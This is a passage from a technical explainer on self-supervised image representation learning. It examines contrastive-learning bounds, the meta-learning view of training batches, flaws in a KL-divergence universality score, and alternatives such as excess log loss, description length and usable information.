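Every step helped, and the steps that don't involve the new objectives helped more than the objectives did. On ImageNet, with 100 epochs of training, CISSL scored 67.7% and DISSL 68.9%, compared with 65.1% for SimCLR and 64.6% for SwAV. CISSL and DISSL had 8,192 features instead of 2,048, so their linear probes also had four times as many weights. Dubois and colleagues found that most of CISSL's gain came from the extra features.

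DISSL also beat SwAV on most of the nine smaller recognition datasets tested, for example by 62.2% to 58.2% on cars. The theorem doesn't predict this result, because it assumes the tasks use the same inputs as pre-training. The test also doesn't show whether the features were better on tasks whose labels change under the augmentations.

### A training batch as a small classification task

Another line of theory starts from the form of the contrastive loss. InfoNCE losses, including SimCLR's, train a model to take one view of an image and pick out another view of the same image from a set of candidates. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes this as supervised classification in which the label is the position of the correct candidate.

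Each batch of N photographs is then a new few-shot task with its own N classes and one example of each. One view of each photograph is the labelled "support" example, and the other views are the "queries" to classify. In the flower and dog example, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a temperature of 0.5, the model gives the right class a probability of e^1.8/(e^1.8 + e^0.2), or 0.83. SimCLR's loss gives 0.71 for the same numbers because it counts both dog views as wrong answers instead of one.

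Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it can quickly learn new ones. In *The Close Relationship Between Contrastive Learning and Meta-Learning*, Ni, Shu and colleagues (2022) argue that contrastive learning is closely related to meta-learning on this distribution of tasks. As evidence, they showed that established meta-learning methods trained on the same tasks performed comparably to SimCLR. One of these methods was Prototypical Networks, which assigns each query to the nearest class centre, like the few-shot test that Ericsson and colleagues used. Ni and colleagues also found that meta-learning techniques, such as augmentations applied to whole tasks, improved contrastive methods and even BYOL, which uses no negatives.

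One such technique treats each largely rotated version of a photograph as a new class. According to *Contrastive and Meta-learning* (2022), a set of notes on the paper, this helps, whereas rotating the views independently by large angles lowers performance because it trains the model to ignore orientation too strongly. Xiao and colleagues' rotation head follows a similar principle.

The relationship also holds in reverse. MAML, a meta-learning method, looks for starting weights that let a model learn a new task in a few training steps. *MAML is a Noisy Contrastive Learner in Classification* (2021) derives MAML's updates and finds that they implicitly perform a noisy form of contrastive learning with labels.

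Meta-learning gives a reason to expect good results on new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, which here are the batches. *Towards the Sparseness of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) concludes that contrastive learning aims at a feature extractor that applies to all tasks, but "all tasks" can only mean tasks like those in the batches. ImageNet yields a huge number of different batches, and in every one of them the correct answer stays the same when colours change, so no batch rewards the encoder for telling a red flower from the same flower in green. Sampling more batches doesn't widen the distribution of tasks, but changing the tasks does, as the rotation example shows. GeSSL, a training method that Qiang, Wang and colleagues propose together with their universality score, also treats batches as tasks and has its own theorem.

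### Encoders with equal loss and unequal features

The bounds by Arora's and HaoChen's teams depend on the contrastive loss and the augmentations, but not on the network or how it is trained. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that such bounds can guarantee nothing when augmentations are disjoint, meaning that no two photographs ever produce the same view.

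Suppose an encoder places four photographs, two of daisies and two of roses, at the corners of a square, with the daisies on the left and the roses on the right. A linear probe can separate the two flowers. A second encoder swaps the features of the upper daisy and the upper rose, for all their views. This swap is always possible because no view belongs to two photographs. Views of one photograph still lie together and the four positions are the same, so the contrastive loss doesn't change. But each kind of flower now occupies two opposite corners, so no linear probe can separate them.

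For N equally common photographs, half in each class, and far fewer features than photographs, Saunshi and colleagues prove that such a swap always exists. For any encoder, another has an equal or lower contrastive loss but a downstream error of at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where d is the number of features. Any bound computed from the loss, the augmentations and d has to hold for the bad encoder as well as the good one, so it can't promise much better than guessing. In HaoChen's graph, every photograph becomes a separate cluster, λ falls to zero and the bound α/λ becomes infinite.

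The effect appears in real training on a small artificial dataset. Each input is a list of numbers that are +1 or −1. The first few determine the label, and the augmentation shrinks the rest. The augmentation is sensible because it changes only numbers that are irrelevant to the label.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect encoder, built by hand | 4.939 | 100 |
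| Bad encoder, built by hand | 4.939 | 50 |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Small neural network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The linear encoder has the worst loss of the five encoders but the best accuracy of the three that were trained. It is too simple to represent the bad solutions. Weight decay barely changed the loss but added 15 points to the neural network's accuracy.

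Saunshi and colleagues found the same with images. They added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 photograph so that each augmented view could be matched to its original by those pixels. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which both have few built-in assumptions about images, reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet-18 but did little better than guessing on the downstream task. The added pixels didn't affect the ResNet-18. With SimCLR's usual augmentations and no added pixels, the three architectures behaved very similarly, but a deliberately modified training procedure still produced an encoder with a low loss and poor accuracy.

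How far this objection applies to ordinary training depends on how much real views overlap. To test this, the researchers trained a network to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class a view came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. By one of their lemmas, this accuracy would limit λ to about 0.01 when there are far fewer features than images, and the error bound in the earlier example would rise from 4% to 40%. But HaoChen and colleagues define their graph over all possible photographs, and they note that the graph of any finite dataset would be nearly empty. Many more photographs would share views among all possible photographs of dogs than among 5,000. The test therefore shows that overlap is rare within a dataset, but it doesn't measure how common overlap is in the population.

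Bounds that take the network into account avoid the problem. For encoders that are linear in a fixed set of features, Saunshi and colleagues prove a bound in which the connectivity of the graph depends on those features. In a simple version of the artificial dataset, where one number determines the label, the error is at most 32k times the gap between the encoder's loss and the lowest loss a linear encoder can reach, where k is the number of coordinates that the augmentation leaves alone. HaoChen and Ma (2022) extend the idea in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, showing that a network of limited capacity recovers the groupings that suit its architecture and ignores many others. Their theory allows far fewer features than clusters, which removes one of the least realistic requirements of the 2021 theorem. Their result also implies that the family of tasks an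 encoder serves depends on the network as well as the augmentations.

### Measured gaps that the theorems leave open

The bounds correctly predict the strong probe scores measured on object recognition, because cropping and colour distortion rarely change which object a photograph shows. The same assumptions explain the measured losses in performance on colour, orientation and fine texture, since those tasks lie outside the family that the augmentations define.

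These theorems don't cover dense tasks. In all of them, an image has a single label that stays the same across its views, whereas a segmentation mask changes with every crop because the object's pixels move. The theorems also describe one feature vector for the whole image and put no constraint on the vectors of individual patches, so they can't explain why patch features deteriorate in long training runs. Dubois and colleagues' theory suggests that longer training should help, since it lowers the loss and brings the encoder closer to the ideal. This matches the rise in ImageNet probe accuracy during DINOv3's training, but not the fall in segmentation scores.

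The theorems don't cover distribution shift either. HaoChen et al. assume that training and test images come from one distribution, and the bound of Arora et al. uses the same latent classes for both. A tissue slide isn't a node in a graph built from web photographs, so the HaoChen bound doesn't apply to it. The theory is compatible with a specialist encoder's advantage on tumours, but it would also be compatible with no advantage.

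The theory also leaves most differences between methods unexplained. The bounds describe encoders that nearly minimize the loss, so methods with similar augmentations should learn features that suit the same tasks. But MoCo v1 outperformed SwAV on skin lesions and did much worse than it on ImageNet. Both had the same architecture, so the possible reasons are the loss, the training settings and the remaining differences in augmentation. MAE doesn't match views, so these theorems don't apply to it.

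Finally, the bounds depend on quantities that are hard to measure. HaoChen's ρ describes a graph of every possible photograph, and Huang's δ requires finding the closest pair among all the views of two images. Researchers can estimate rough substitutes on small datasets, but can't compute the bound for a given encoder on a new task and compare it with another encoder's.

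## Scoring distance from an optimal model with KL divergence

A score based on an encoder's actual predictions avoids the quantities that make the theorems' bounds hard to compute. If researchers knew what the best possible model would predict for each test image, they could measure how far an encoder falls short of it on every task. Qiang, Wang and colleagues propose such a score, the σ-measurement, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The idea is sound, but their formula gives an infinite score on their own example, and the corrected version requires information that researchers lack for most real tasks.

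### Log loss and KL divergence

A classifier on top of an encoder usually outputs a probability for each class. Suppose it gives a photograph 0.81 for daisy, 0.09 for rose, 0.03 for tulip and 0.07 for poppy. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct class. If the flower is a daisy, the log loss is −log 0.81, or 0.211 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If it is a rose, the log loss is 2.41. A model that spreads its probability evenly over C classes has a log loss of log C, which is 0.69 for two classes and 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

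Log loss compares a prediction with a single correct answer, while KL divergence compares it with a whole distribution. For a true distribution p and a prediction q over the same classes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Classes with $p_c = 0$ add nothing to the sum. The divergence is infinite if $q_c = 0$ for a class that can occur. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

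KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose 90% of skin lesions with a certain appearance are benign and 10% are malignant, and a model predicts 80% and 20%. The divergence is 0.037 with the true distribution first and 0.044 with the prediction first. The difference is much larger for a model that assigns 100% probability to benign. With the true distribution first, its divergence is infinite, because it assigns zero probability to an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. With the prediction first, it is only 0.105, so this order hardly penalises a dangerous kind of overconfidence.

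### The definition of universality

Qiang, Wang and colleagues divide universality into two requirements. Learning universality means that during training, the model should do well on each training task quickly and with few examples. Evaluation universality means that the trained model should do about as well as the best task-specific model on every test task. They relate both requirements to discriminability (telling classes apart), generalization (working on new data) and transferability (working on new tasks).

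This definition is more precise than most uses of the word "universal". *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) states that "universal" and "general-purpose" have no consistent meaning in meta-learning, and it offers its own formal definition of "practical universality". It also points out that current meta-learning methods work only on narrow distributions of tasks with fixed features and labels.

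The score appears in *Explicitly Modeling Universality into Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), in the version dated 23 May 2024. The same paper has also circulated as *On the Universality of Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, with a σ-measurement too. In simplified notation, the formula is

$$\sigma(f_\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(x_{i,j})\,\|\,\pi^{*}(x_{i,j})\big)$$

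Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights θ, M is the number of test tasks, $N_i$ is the number of samples in task i, and $x_{i,j}$ is the j-th sample in task i. $\pi_\theta(x_{i,j})$ is the model's class distribution for that sample, and $\pi^{*}(x_{i,j})$ is the optimal model's. A lower score is better, and a model that matched the optimal model on every sample would score zero.

The formula covers only evaluation universality, since it doesn't count the labels or training steps the model needed. It also scores predictions rather than features, so its value depends on both the head and the encoder.

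### The paper's worked example

Qiang, Wang and colleagues illustrate the score with the prediction [0.81, 0.09, 0.03, 0.07], the same numbers as in the flower example. Their optimal model's output is "one-hot", meaning that it gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The formula puts the prediction first, so the divergence is

$$0.81\log\frac{0.81}{1}+0.09\log\frac{0.09}{0}+0.03\log\frac{0.03}{0}+0.07\log\frac{0.07}{0}=\infty$$

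The example is typical. Classifiers normally produce probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every class a nonzero probability. With a one-hot reference, the formula as written is therefore infinite for every such model, however good or bad.

The calculation in the example uses the opposite order, with the true distribution first. Three of the four terms then disappear, leaving 1 × log(1/0.81), or 0.211 with natural logarithms. The paper prints 0.0924. Base 10 would give 0.0915 and base 2 would give 0.304, so the printed number probably contains an arithmetic slip. The paper's appendix on loss functions also defines KL divergence with the true distribution first, which suggests that the order in the main formula is a mistake.

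If the true distribution is the first argument of the KL divergence and is one-hot, the σ-measurement is the log loss summed over all test samples. The rest of the analysis puts the true distribution first.

### How confidence changes the score

Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about [0.979, 0.012, 0.001, 0.007]. The model still predicts daisy, but its score falls from 0.211 to 0.021. Both models are equally useful to someone who needs only the name of the flower, yet the second scores about ten times better.

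If the flower is a rose, however, sharpening raises the log loss from 2.41 to 4.42. If the original probabilities were accurate, so that 81% of the photographs that receive this prediction show daisies, 9% show roses, and so on, sharpening raises the average log loss over those photographs from 0.68 to 0.96. On a full test set, sharpening lowers the average log loss only if the model was underconfident.

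This property is called calibration. A model is well calibrated if the classes to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Two encoders with the same accuracy on every task can have different σ-measurements because the head on one of them is worse calibrated. A standard remedy is temperature scaling, which replaces each probability $q_c$ with $q_c^{1/T}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, and chooses T to minimise the log loss on separate labelled data. The squaring in the example corresponds to T = 0.5.

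Whether to recalibrate the predictions before scoring them depends on what the score is for. A doctor deciding whether to remove a lesion needs accurate probabilities, so poor calibration is a defect in the predictions. When comparing encoders, poor calibration is mostly a distraction, because changing a single number in the head can change the score substantially without changing the features.

### Tasks with ambiguous labels

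A one-hot reference assumes that an ideal model always knows the answer. For the skin lesions, it can't, because nothing in the photograph separates the benign 90% from the malignant 10%. The best possible prediction is 0.9 and 0.1. Its log loss is 0.105 when the lesion is benign and 2.303 when it is malignant, which averages to

$$0.9\times 0.105+0.1\times 2.303=0.325$$

The Bayes-optimal model, which predicts the true class probabilities, therefore scores 0.325 per lesion against one-hot labels, and its KL divergence from those probabilities is zero. The 0.325 is the entropy of the labels, which measures the uncertainty that remains after making full use of the photograph.

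This floor does not affect the ranking of models on the same test samples, because it adds the same amount to each model's score. It does affect conclusions about how universal a model is. Suppose a model has an average log loss of 0.362 on the lesions and 0.200 on a task of telling flowers from dogs, where every photograph is clear:

| Task | Model's log loss | Best possible log loss | Difference |
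|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.362 | 0.325 | 0.037 |
| Flowers and dogs | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |

The model scores worse on lesions than on flowers and dogs when measured against one-hot labels, even though it is nearly perfect on lesions compared with the best possible model and has considerable room to improve on the other two. The last column therefore shows more accurately which tasks the encoder fails on.

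### Adding up over tasks and samples

The σ-measurement is a sum, so it increases with every task and every sample added to the test. A model with an average log loss of 0.2 scores 1,000 on five tasks with 1,000 images each, and it scores 2,000 on ten such tasks, although it performs no worse. Researchers can compare scores only if they use the same tasks and test sets.

The sum also gives large test sets more weight. Suppose that one task has 50,000 test images, as ImageNet does, and another has 100:

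| Model | Average log loss, large task | Average log loss, small task | Sum over all samples | Mean of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2.00 | 10,200 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.50 | 10,550 | 0.36 |

Model A has the better sum, although it is four times worse on the small task and only slightly better on the large one. Specialist datasets tend to be small, so the sum gives the least weight to the tasks that are the hardest tests of universality.

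Averaging within each task first removes this problem, but tasks with many classes still tend to have a larger log loss, since guessing uniformly gives a loss of 6.91 on a 1,000-class task and 0.69 on a two-class task. A mean over tasks can also obscure one bad failure that would show in the worst task's score.

### Batches as test tasks

GeSSL treats each unlabelled batch as a task and each photograph in it as its own class. A low score on these tasks shows only that a model can match two views of the same photograph.

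Suppose a batch contains photographs of two different daisies, and the encoder gives all daisies the same features. When the model has to match a view of one daisy to its photograph, it gives each of the two photographs a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 0.69. These features would be ideal for naming the species. An encoder that told the daisies apart by their backgrounds would have a much lower loss on the matching task, but its features might be worse for naming flowers.

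When the true distribution is one-hot and is the first argument of the KL divergence, the σ-measurement on batch tasks is an InfoNCE contrastive loss, summed instead of averaged. A score based on these tasks therefore can't tell apart the two hand-built encoders of Saunshi and colleagues, which had equal contrastive losses but very different downstream accuracies.

Temperature and batch size also change the loss, even when the encoder stays the same. In the example with one flower and one dog, where the similarities are 0.9 and 0.1, the log loss is 0.184 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.0003 at a temperature of 0.1. The loss from pure guessing is log N for a batch of N photographs, so it rises from 5.5 for a batch of 256 to 8.3 for a batch of 4,096.

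### Scores on image and video tasks

Qiang, Wang and colleagues used the σ-measurement to compare self-supervised models on five image tasks and five video tasks, and normalised the results. The comparison is hard to interpret because the formula requires a class distribution for every sample, which an image classifier produces directly but a detector or a tracker does not.

A detector such as Faster R-CNN produces class probabilities for each region it proposes, with "background" as an extra class. A researcher could compare those with the region's true class. But the proposed regions differ between encoders, so the models would not be scored on the same samples. Using the true boxes would give every model the same samples but leave out box placement, which is a large part of detection. On Pascal VOC, a score that excluded box placement could miss most of MoCo's advantage over supervised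 pre-training.

Tracking has a similar problem. When UniTrack carries an outline forward, it gives each position in the new frame a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as the probability that the position belongs to the object. In the earlier example, the position with a value of 0.88 would have a log loss of 0.128 if it does belong to the object. For linking people across frames, a researcher could use a softmax to turn the similarities between a new detection and the existing tracks into probabilities, but the score would depend on the temperature they choose. Neither calculation captures drift, in which one mistake makes the following frames harder, unless the tracker's own earlier output supplies the labels.

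Counting each position as a sample would also distort a sum over tasks. A segmentation mask for a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so one segmented image would contribute about as many terms as the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. Neighbouring pixels are usually similarly hard to predict, so these terms provide far less evidence than the same number of independent samples would.

In depth estimation and box placement, the model predicts numbers instead of classes. KL divergence can still apply if both the model and the reference output a probability distribution over those numbers. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and means that differ by d, the KL divergence is d²/(2s²). A depth error of 0.2 metres then gives a divergence of 2 if s is 0.1 metres and 0.02 if s is 1 metre. Unless the model learns to estimate s, the researcher's choice of s determines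 how much depth counts compared with the other tasks.

### Normalised scores

Normalisation makes scores easier to plot but can change the ranking when a researcher combines tasks. A common method is to divide each score by the worst score on the same task. This keeps the order of models within a task, but the combined score of one model then depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose A and B have these average scores, where lower is better:

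| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Sum | Normalised sum, A and B only | Normalised sum, with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | – | 2.0 |

A beats B when the two are compared alone. Adding C, a model that does badly on the first task, makes the difference between A and B on that task look smaller, so B moves ahead even though neither A nor B has changed. Dividing by a fixed reference, such as the log loss of guessing, would avoid this.

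It is also unclear whether a high or low score is better. *Explicitly Modeling Universality into Self-Supervised Learning* defines the score so that a low value means a model is close to optimal, but its discussion of the ten-task results seems to treat a low score as a sign of poor universality. The two would agree if normalisation also reversed the scale, for example by subtracting each score from 1. Otherwise, they rank the models in opposite orders. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which models are more universal.

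### Excess log loss

The idea behind the score survives if the formula puts the Bayes-optimal distribution first, uses true class probabilities instead of one-hot labels, and averages over samples within each task. For task t, let $p_t(y\mid x)$ be the true probability of class y given the input x, and let $q_t(y\mid x)$ be the probability from the encoder and its head. The repaired score is

$$R_t=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q_t(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

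Splitting the logarithm in the KL formula shows what this measures. For one input x,

$$\sum_y p_t(y\mid x)\log\frac{p_t(y\mid x)}{q_t(y\mid x)}=-\sum_y p_t(y\mid x)\log q_t(y\mid x)-\Big(-\sum_y p_t(y\mid x)\log p_t(y\mid x)\Big)$$

The first part on the right is the model's expected log loss on that input, and the part in brackets is the expected log loss of the Bayes-optimal model. Averaging over inputs gives

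$$R_t=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_t(y\mid x)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_t(y\mid x)\right]$$

The repaired score is the excess log loss, which is the model's loss minus the lowest loss any model could have. In the lesion example, the model that predicts 80% and 20% has a log loss of 0.362, and the lowest possible loss is 0.325. The difference, 0.037, equals the KL divergence with the true distribution as its first argument.

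The identity holds only when the true distribution is the first argument of the divergence. If the prediction came first, the average divergence would still be zero only for a perfect model, but it would not equal a difference of two log losses, and test labels alone would not be enough to compare models by it.

A model is then universal over a family of tasks, to within ε, if $R_t$ is at most ε on every task in the family. Any claim of universality, including this one, needs to specify the head and the number of labels.

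A small excess log loss also guarantees near-optimal accuracy. If the model always chooses its most probable class, its error rate exceeds that of the Bayes-optimal model by at most $\sqrt{2R_t}$. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the class probabilities of two distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small. An excess of 0.005 guarantees an error rate within 10 percentage points of the optimum, and an excess of 0.0002 guarantees 2 points. The bound is loose, and high accuracy does not guarantee a small excess log loss. For example, a model that gives the right class a probability of 0.51 on every clear photograph makes no errors but has an excess log loss of 0.67.

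### How much of the excess comes from the encoder

Excess log loss can also separate error caused by the encoder from error caused by the head. Suppose a dataset has two equally common kinds of lesion, and 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second are benign. If an encoder gives both kinds the same features, the best any head can do is predict a 70% chance of benign for every lesion. That head has an average log loss of 0.611, compared with 0.509 for the Bayes-optimal model, so the encoder causes an excess log loss of 0.102 that no head can remove.

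Accuracy would not reveal this loss. A head that always answers "benign" is right 70% of the time, and so is the Bayes-optimal model, which can only guess on the second kind. But the encoder has discarded the difference between a 10% and a 50% risk of cancer, which a doctor would want to know.

Now suppose that the best linear head reaches 0.640 on these features, and that a linear head trained on a small labelled set reaches 0.700. The total excess of 0.191 then has three parts:

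| Source | Excess log loss |
|---|---|
| Information missing from the features | 0.102 |
| Information that a linear head can't use | 0.029 |
| Too few labels to find the best linear head | 0.060 |

Only a different encoder would remove the first part of the excess. A more flexible head would shrink the second part, though such a head usually needs more labels, and more labels would shrink the third. Measuring the first part exactly would require the best possible head, but training increasingly flexible heads gives an upper limit on it. MAE's low linear-probe scores come partly from the second part.

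### Estimating the best possible loss

Excess log loss is the model's log loss minus that of the Bayes-optimal model. The model's loss is easy to estimate from labelled test images, although one confident mistake can distort the estimate on a small test set. If a model gives the correct class a probability of one in a million, the log loss on that image is 13.8, which adds 0.138 to the average over 100 images. The Bayes-optimal loss is unknown for nearly every real task, because each photograph usually has only one label, which doesn't show how often an identical-looking photograph would have a different one.

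The best available specialist model is an obvious substitute for the Bayes-optimal one, but it understates the true excess loss because no model can beat the Bayes-optimal one. For example, if a general encoder has a log loss of 0.50 on a task, the best specialist has 0.45 and the Bayes-optimal model has 0.325, the measured gap is 0.05 but the true gap is 0.175. The encoder could look universal only because nobody has built a good specialist. This is a realistic worry for chest CT scans, where the specialist model compared with DINOv3 had little training data.

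When the reference is a specialist, the difference in log loss is also safer than the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. Suppose that for the lesions with a 90% chance of being benign, the specialist predicts 70% and the general encoder predicts 90%. The KL divergence from the specialist's distribution to the encoder's is 0.154, while a copy of the specialist would score zero, so the encoder scores worse than the copy even though its prediction is correct. The encoder's log loss minus the specialist's is 0.325 − 0.441 = −0.116, which is negative because the encoder is better.

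Another approach is to ask several people to label each image and treat the shares of their answers as the true distribution. This works poorly with few people. If ten people label each lesion and each independently answers "benign" with a probability of 0.9, all ten will agree about 35% of the time, making the image look unambiguous. The average entropy computed from their answers is 0.267 instead of 0.325, so a perfect model would appear to have an excess of 0.058. More annotators reduce this error but raise the cost of labeling each image. For many medical images, the share of doctors who diagnose an illness also differs from the chance that the patient has it.

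Labeling errors also make it unclear whether the optimal model should predict the recorded labels or the real species. Suppose annotators randomly mislabel 5% of daisies as chrysanthemums. The model that best predicts the recorded labels gives every daisy a 5% chance of being a chrysanthemum and has a log loss of 0.199. A model that assigns 99.9% probability to the real species has a clearly worse log loss of 0.346 on the same labels, although it predicts the real species better.

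Researchers who create their own data can know the exact optimum. For example, they can make lesions of a given appearance benign 90% of the time, compute $p_t$ for every image, and measure the excess log loss without estimating the lowest possible loss. In Saunshi and colleagues' artificial data, the inputs completely determined the labels, so the lowest possible loss was zero. However, artificial tasks include only the kinds of variation their designers thought of, and real tissue slides or ultrasound scans contain many others.

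Ranking encoders on one real task does not require knowing the optimal model's log loss. That floor is the same for every encoder, so it cancels in the difference between two models' log losses on the same test images. If two encoders have log losses of 0.50 and 0.45, the second is better by 0.05 whatever the floor is. The unknown floor is a problem only for measuring how close the better encoder comes to the best possible model, or for finding which of several tasks it falls furthest short on.

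## Other ways to score a representation across many tasks

Excess log loss compares an encoder with the best possible model, whose loss researchers rarely know, and it measures the encoder at only one number of labels. Other scores avoid one or the other of these limits. Their requirements range from several trained heads to just a set of unlabelled images.

| Score | What it needs | What it estimates |
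|---|---|---|
| Description length | Labels, and heads trained on growing shares of them | How cheaply a head can learn the task |
| Surplus description length | The same, plus a target loss | The cost of reaching that loss |
| Usable information | Labels and one trained head | How far a given kind of head can improve on guessing |
| Risk decomposition | Labels, several probes and a supervised network | Which stage of training causes the errors |
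| LEEP | Labels and the model's original classifier | Accuracy after transfer |
| LogME | Labels and features | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
| RankMe | Unlabelled images | Which run of a training method will transfer best |

### The cost of learning a task

Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019). *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) turned it into a score for representations.

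Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the features of every example, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A label to which their shared head gives probability q costs −log₂ q bits, so a head with a low log loss makes the message short. Bob can't use a head trained on labels he hasn't received, so they build it in stages. Alice sends a first block of labels at the price of uniform guessing, and both of them train the same head on that block. She uses this head to send the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. For K classes and S blocks, the first of which holds m labels, the total length is

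$$\text{length}=m\log_2 K+\sum_{s=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\in B_s}\log_2\frac{1}{q_s(y_j\mid x_j)}$$

where $B_s$ is the set of examples in block s and $q_s$ is the head trained on all the blocks before it. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data. An encoder gets a short code if heads on its features predict well after only a few labels.

They tested the score on ELMo, a language model, so their evidence comes from text, not images. A head had to predict each word's part of speech from one layer's features. In a control task, every distinct word had a random tag, which the head could only memorise. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%). But the code was much longer for the control task, at 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten versions of the head, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong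 order eight times and code length never did. An alternative code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the head's weights, gave similar results.

Code length still depends on how many labels Alice has to send. Suppose that one encoder keeps only coarse features and another keeps more detail, and that heads on a two-class task reach these log losses, in nats:

| Labels used to train the head | Coarse encoder | Detailed encoder |
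|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The encoders' ranking by loss reverses somewhere between 100 and 1,000 labels. If the blocks end at these four sizes, the coarse encoder's code for 1,000 labels is 10 × 0.69 + 90 × 0.50 + 900 × 0.30, or 322 nats, compared with 474 for the detailed one. For 10,000 labels, the detailed encoder has the shorter code, at 2,274 nats compared with 2,572.

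Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found such a reversal on MNIST handwritten digits. They compared features from a small network trained on CIFAR-10, features from an autoencoder trained on MNIST itself, and the raw pixels. With 60 labels, the autoencoder had the lowest loss (0.70, against 0.88 for the CIFAR-10 network and 1.54 for pixels). With 31,936 labels, it had the highest (0.13, against 0.05 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.10 for pixels). Its code was still slightly shorter than that of the pixels, because code length also counts the loss on the early labels, where the autoencoder did better.

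Their remedy is to fix the loss instead of the number of labels. The user chooses a tolerance ε that counts as solving the task. One score, ε sample complexity, is the smallest number of labels with which a head reaches that loss. The other, surplus description length, adds up the loss above the tolerance:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(n)-\varepsilon\big)$$

L(n) is the average log loss of a head trained on n labels. If ε is the Bayes-optimal loss, this measure is the excess log loss summed over every label budget. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the CIFAR-10 features needed 3,395 labels to reach the target and the pixels needed 31,936, while the autoencoder did not reach it with all the available labels. When the data run out before a representation reaches the target, the method gives a lower limit instead of a ranking.

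These scores no longer depend on the size of the dataset, but they do depend on ε. In the example with the coarse and detailed encoders, a change of 0.1 in the tolerance reverses the result:

| Score | Coarse encoder | Detailed encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed for a loss of 0.3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Surplus description length, ε = 0.3 | 22 | 174 |
| Labels needed for a loss of 0.2 | never reached | 1,000 |
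| Surplus description length, ε = 0.2 | infinite | 274 |

The infinite value assumes that the coarse encoder's loss levels off at 0.24. Whitney and colleagues recommend setting ε to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data. That model is a specialist, and if it is weak, the target is too easy.

### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the label. It is a poor score for encoders because processing the input can't increase it, so raw pixels always score at least as high as any features computed from them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an intercepted coded message. The encrypted text contains all the information in the original, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it.

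Their alternative limits the reader to a family of predictors V, such as all linear heads:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that predictors in $\mathcal V$ can reach when they use $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest they can reach without $X$. Decrypting a message or running an encoder on a photograph can increase the difference $H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$.

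The earlier square of cats, dogs, oranges and lemons shows how much the family matters. If all four groups are equally common, two features at the corners of a square contain no linearly usable information for separating cats and lemons from dogs and oranges. The best linear head does no better than guessing, with a loss of 0.69. For a head that can multiply the two features, the same representation contains 0.69 nats, the most possible for two equally common classes.

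Usable information measures how much a representation lowers log loss compared with guessing. Researchers can estimate it without knowing the Bayes-optimal loss, which they need for excess log loss, but it doesn't measure how much further the loss could fall. On a single task, the loss from guessing, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$, is the same for every encoder, so ranking encoders by usable information gives the same order as ranking them by the loss of the best head.

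Xu and colleagues also prove a loose bound on the estimation error. For linear predictors with inputs and targets of length at most 1, 10,000 examples guarantee an error below about 0.32 with 90% confidence, but the quantity being estimated can't exceed 0.5. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses V-information to compare two representations, with V limiting how complex the translation from one to the other can be.

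### Splitting the error into four parts

Description length shows that one encoder needs more labels than another, but not why. Dubois and colleagues, who had earlier characterised ideal representations, split the error of a linear probe into four parts in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023). They measure each part by changing one condition at a time:

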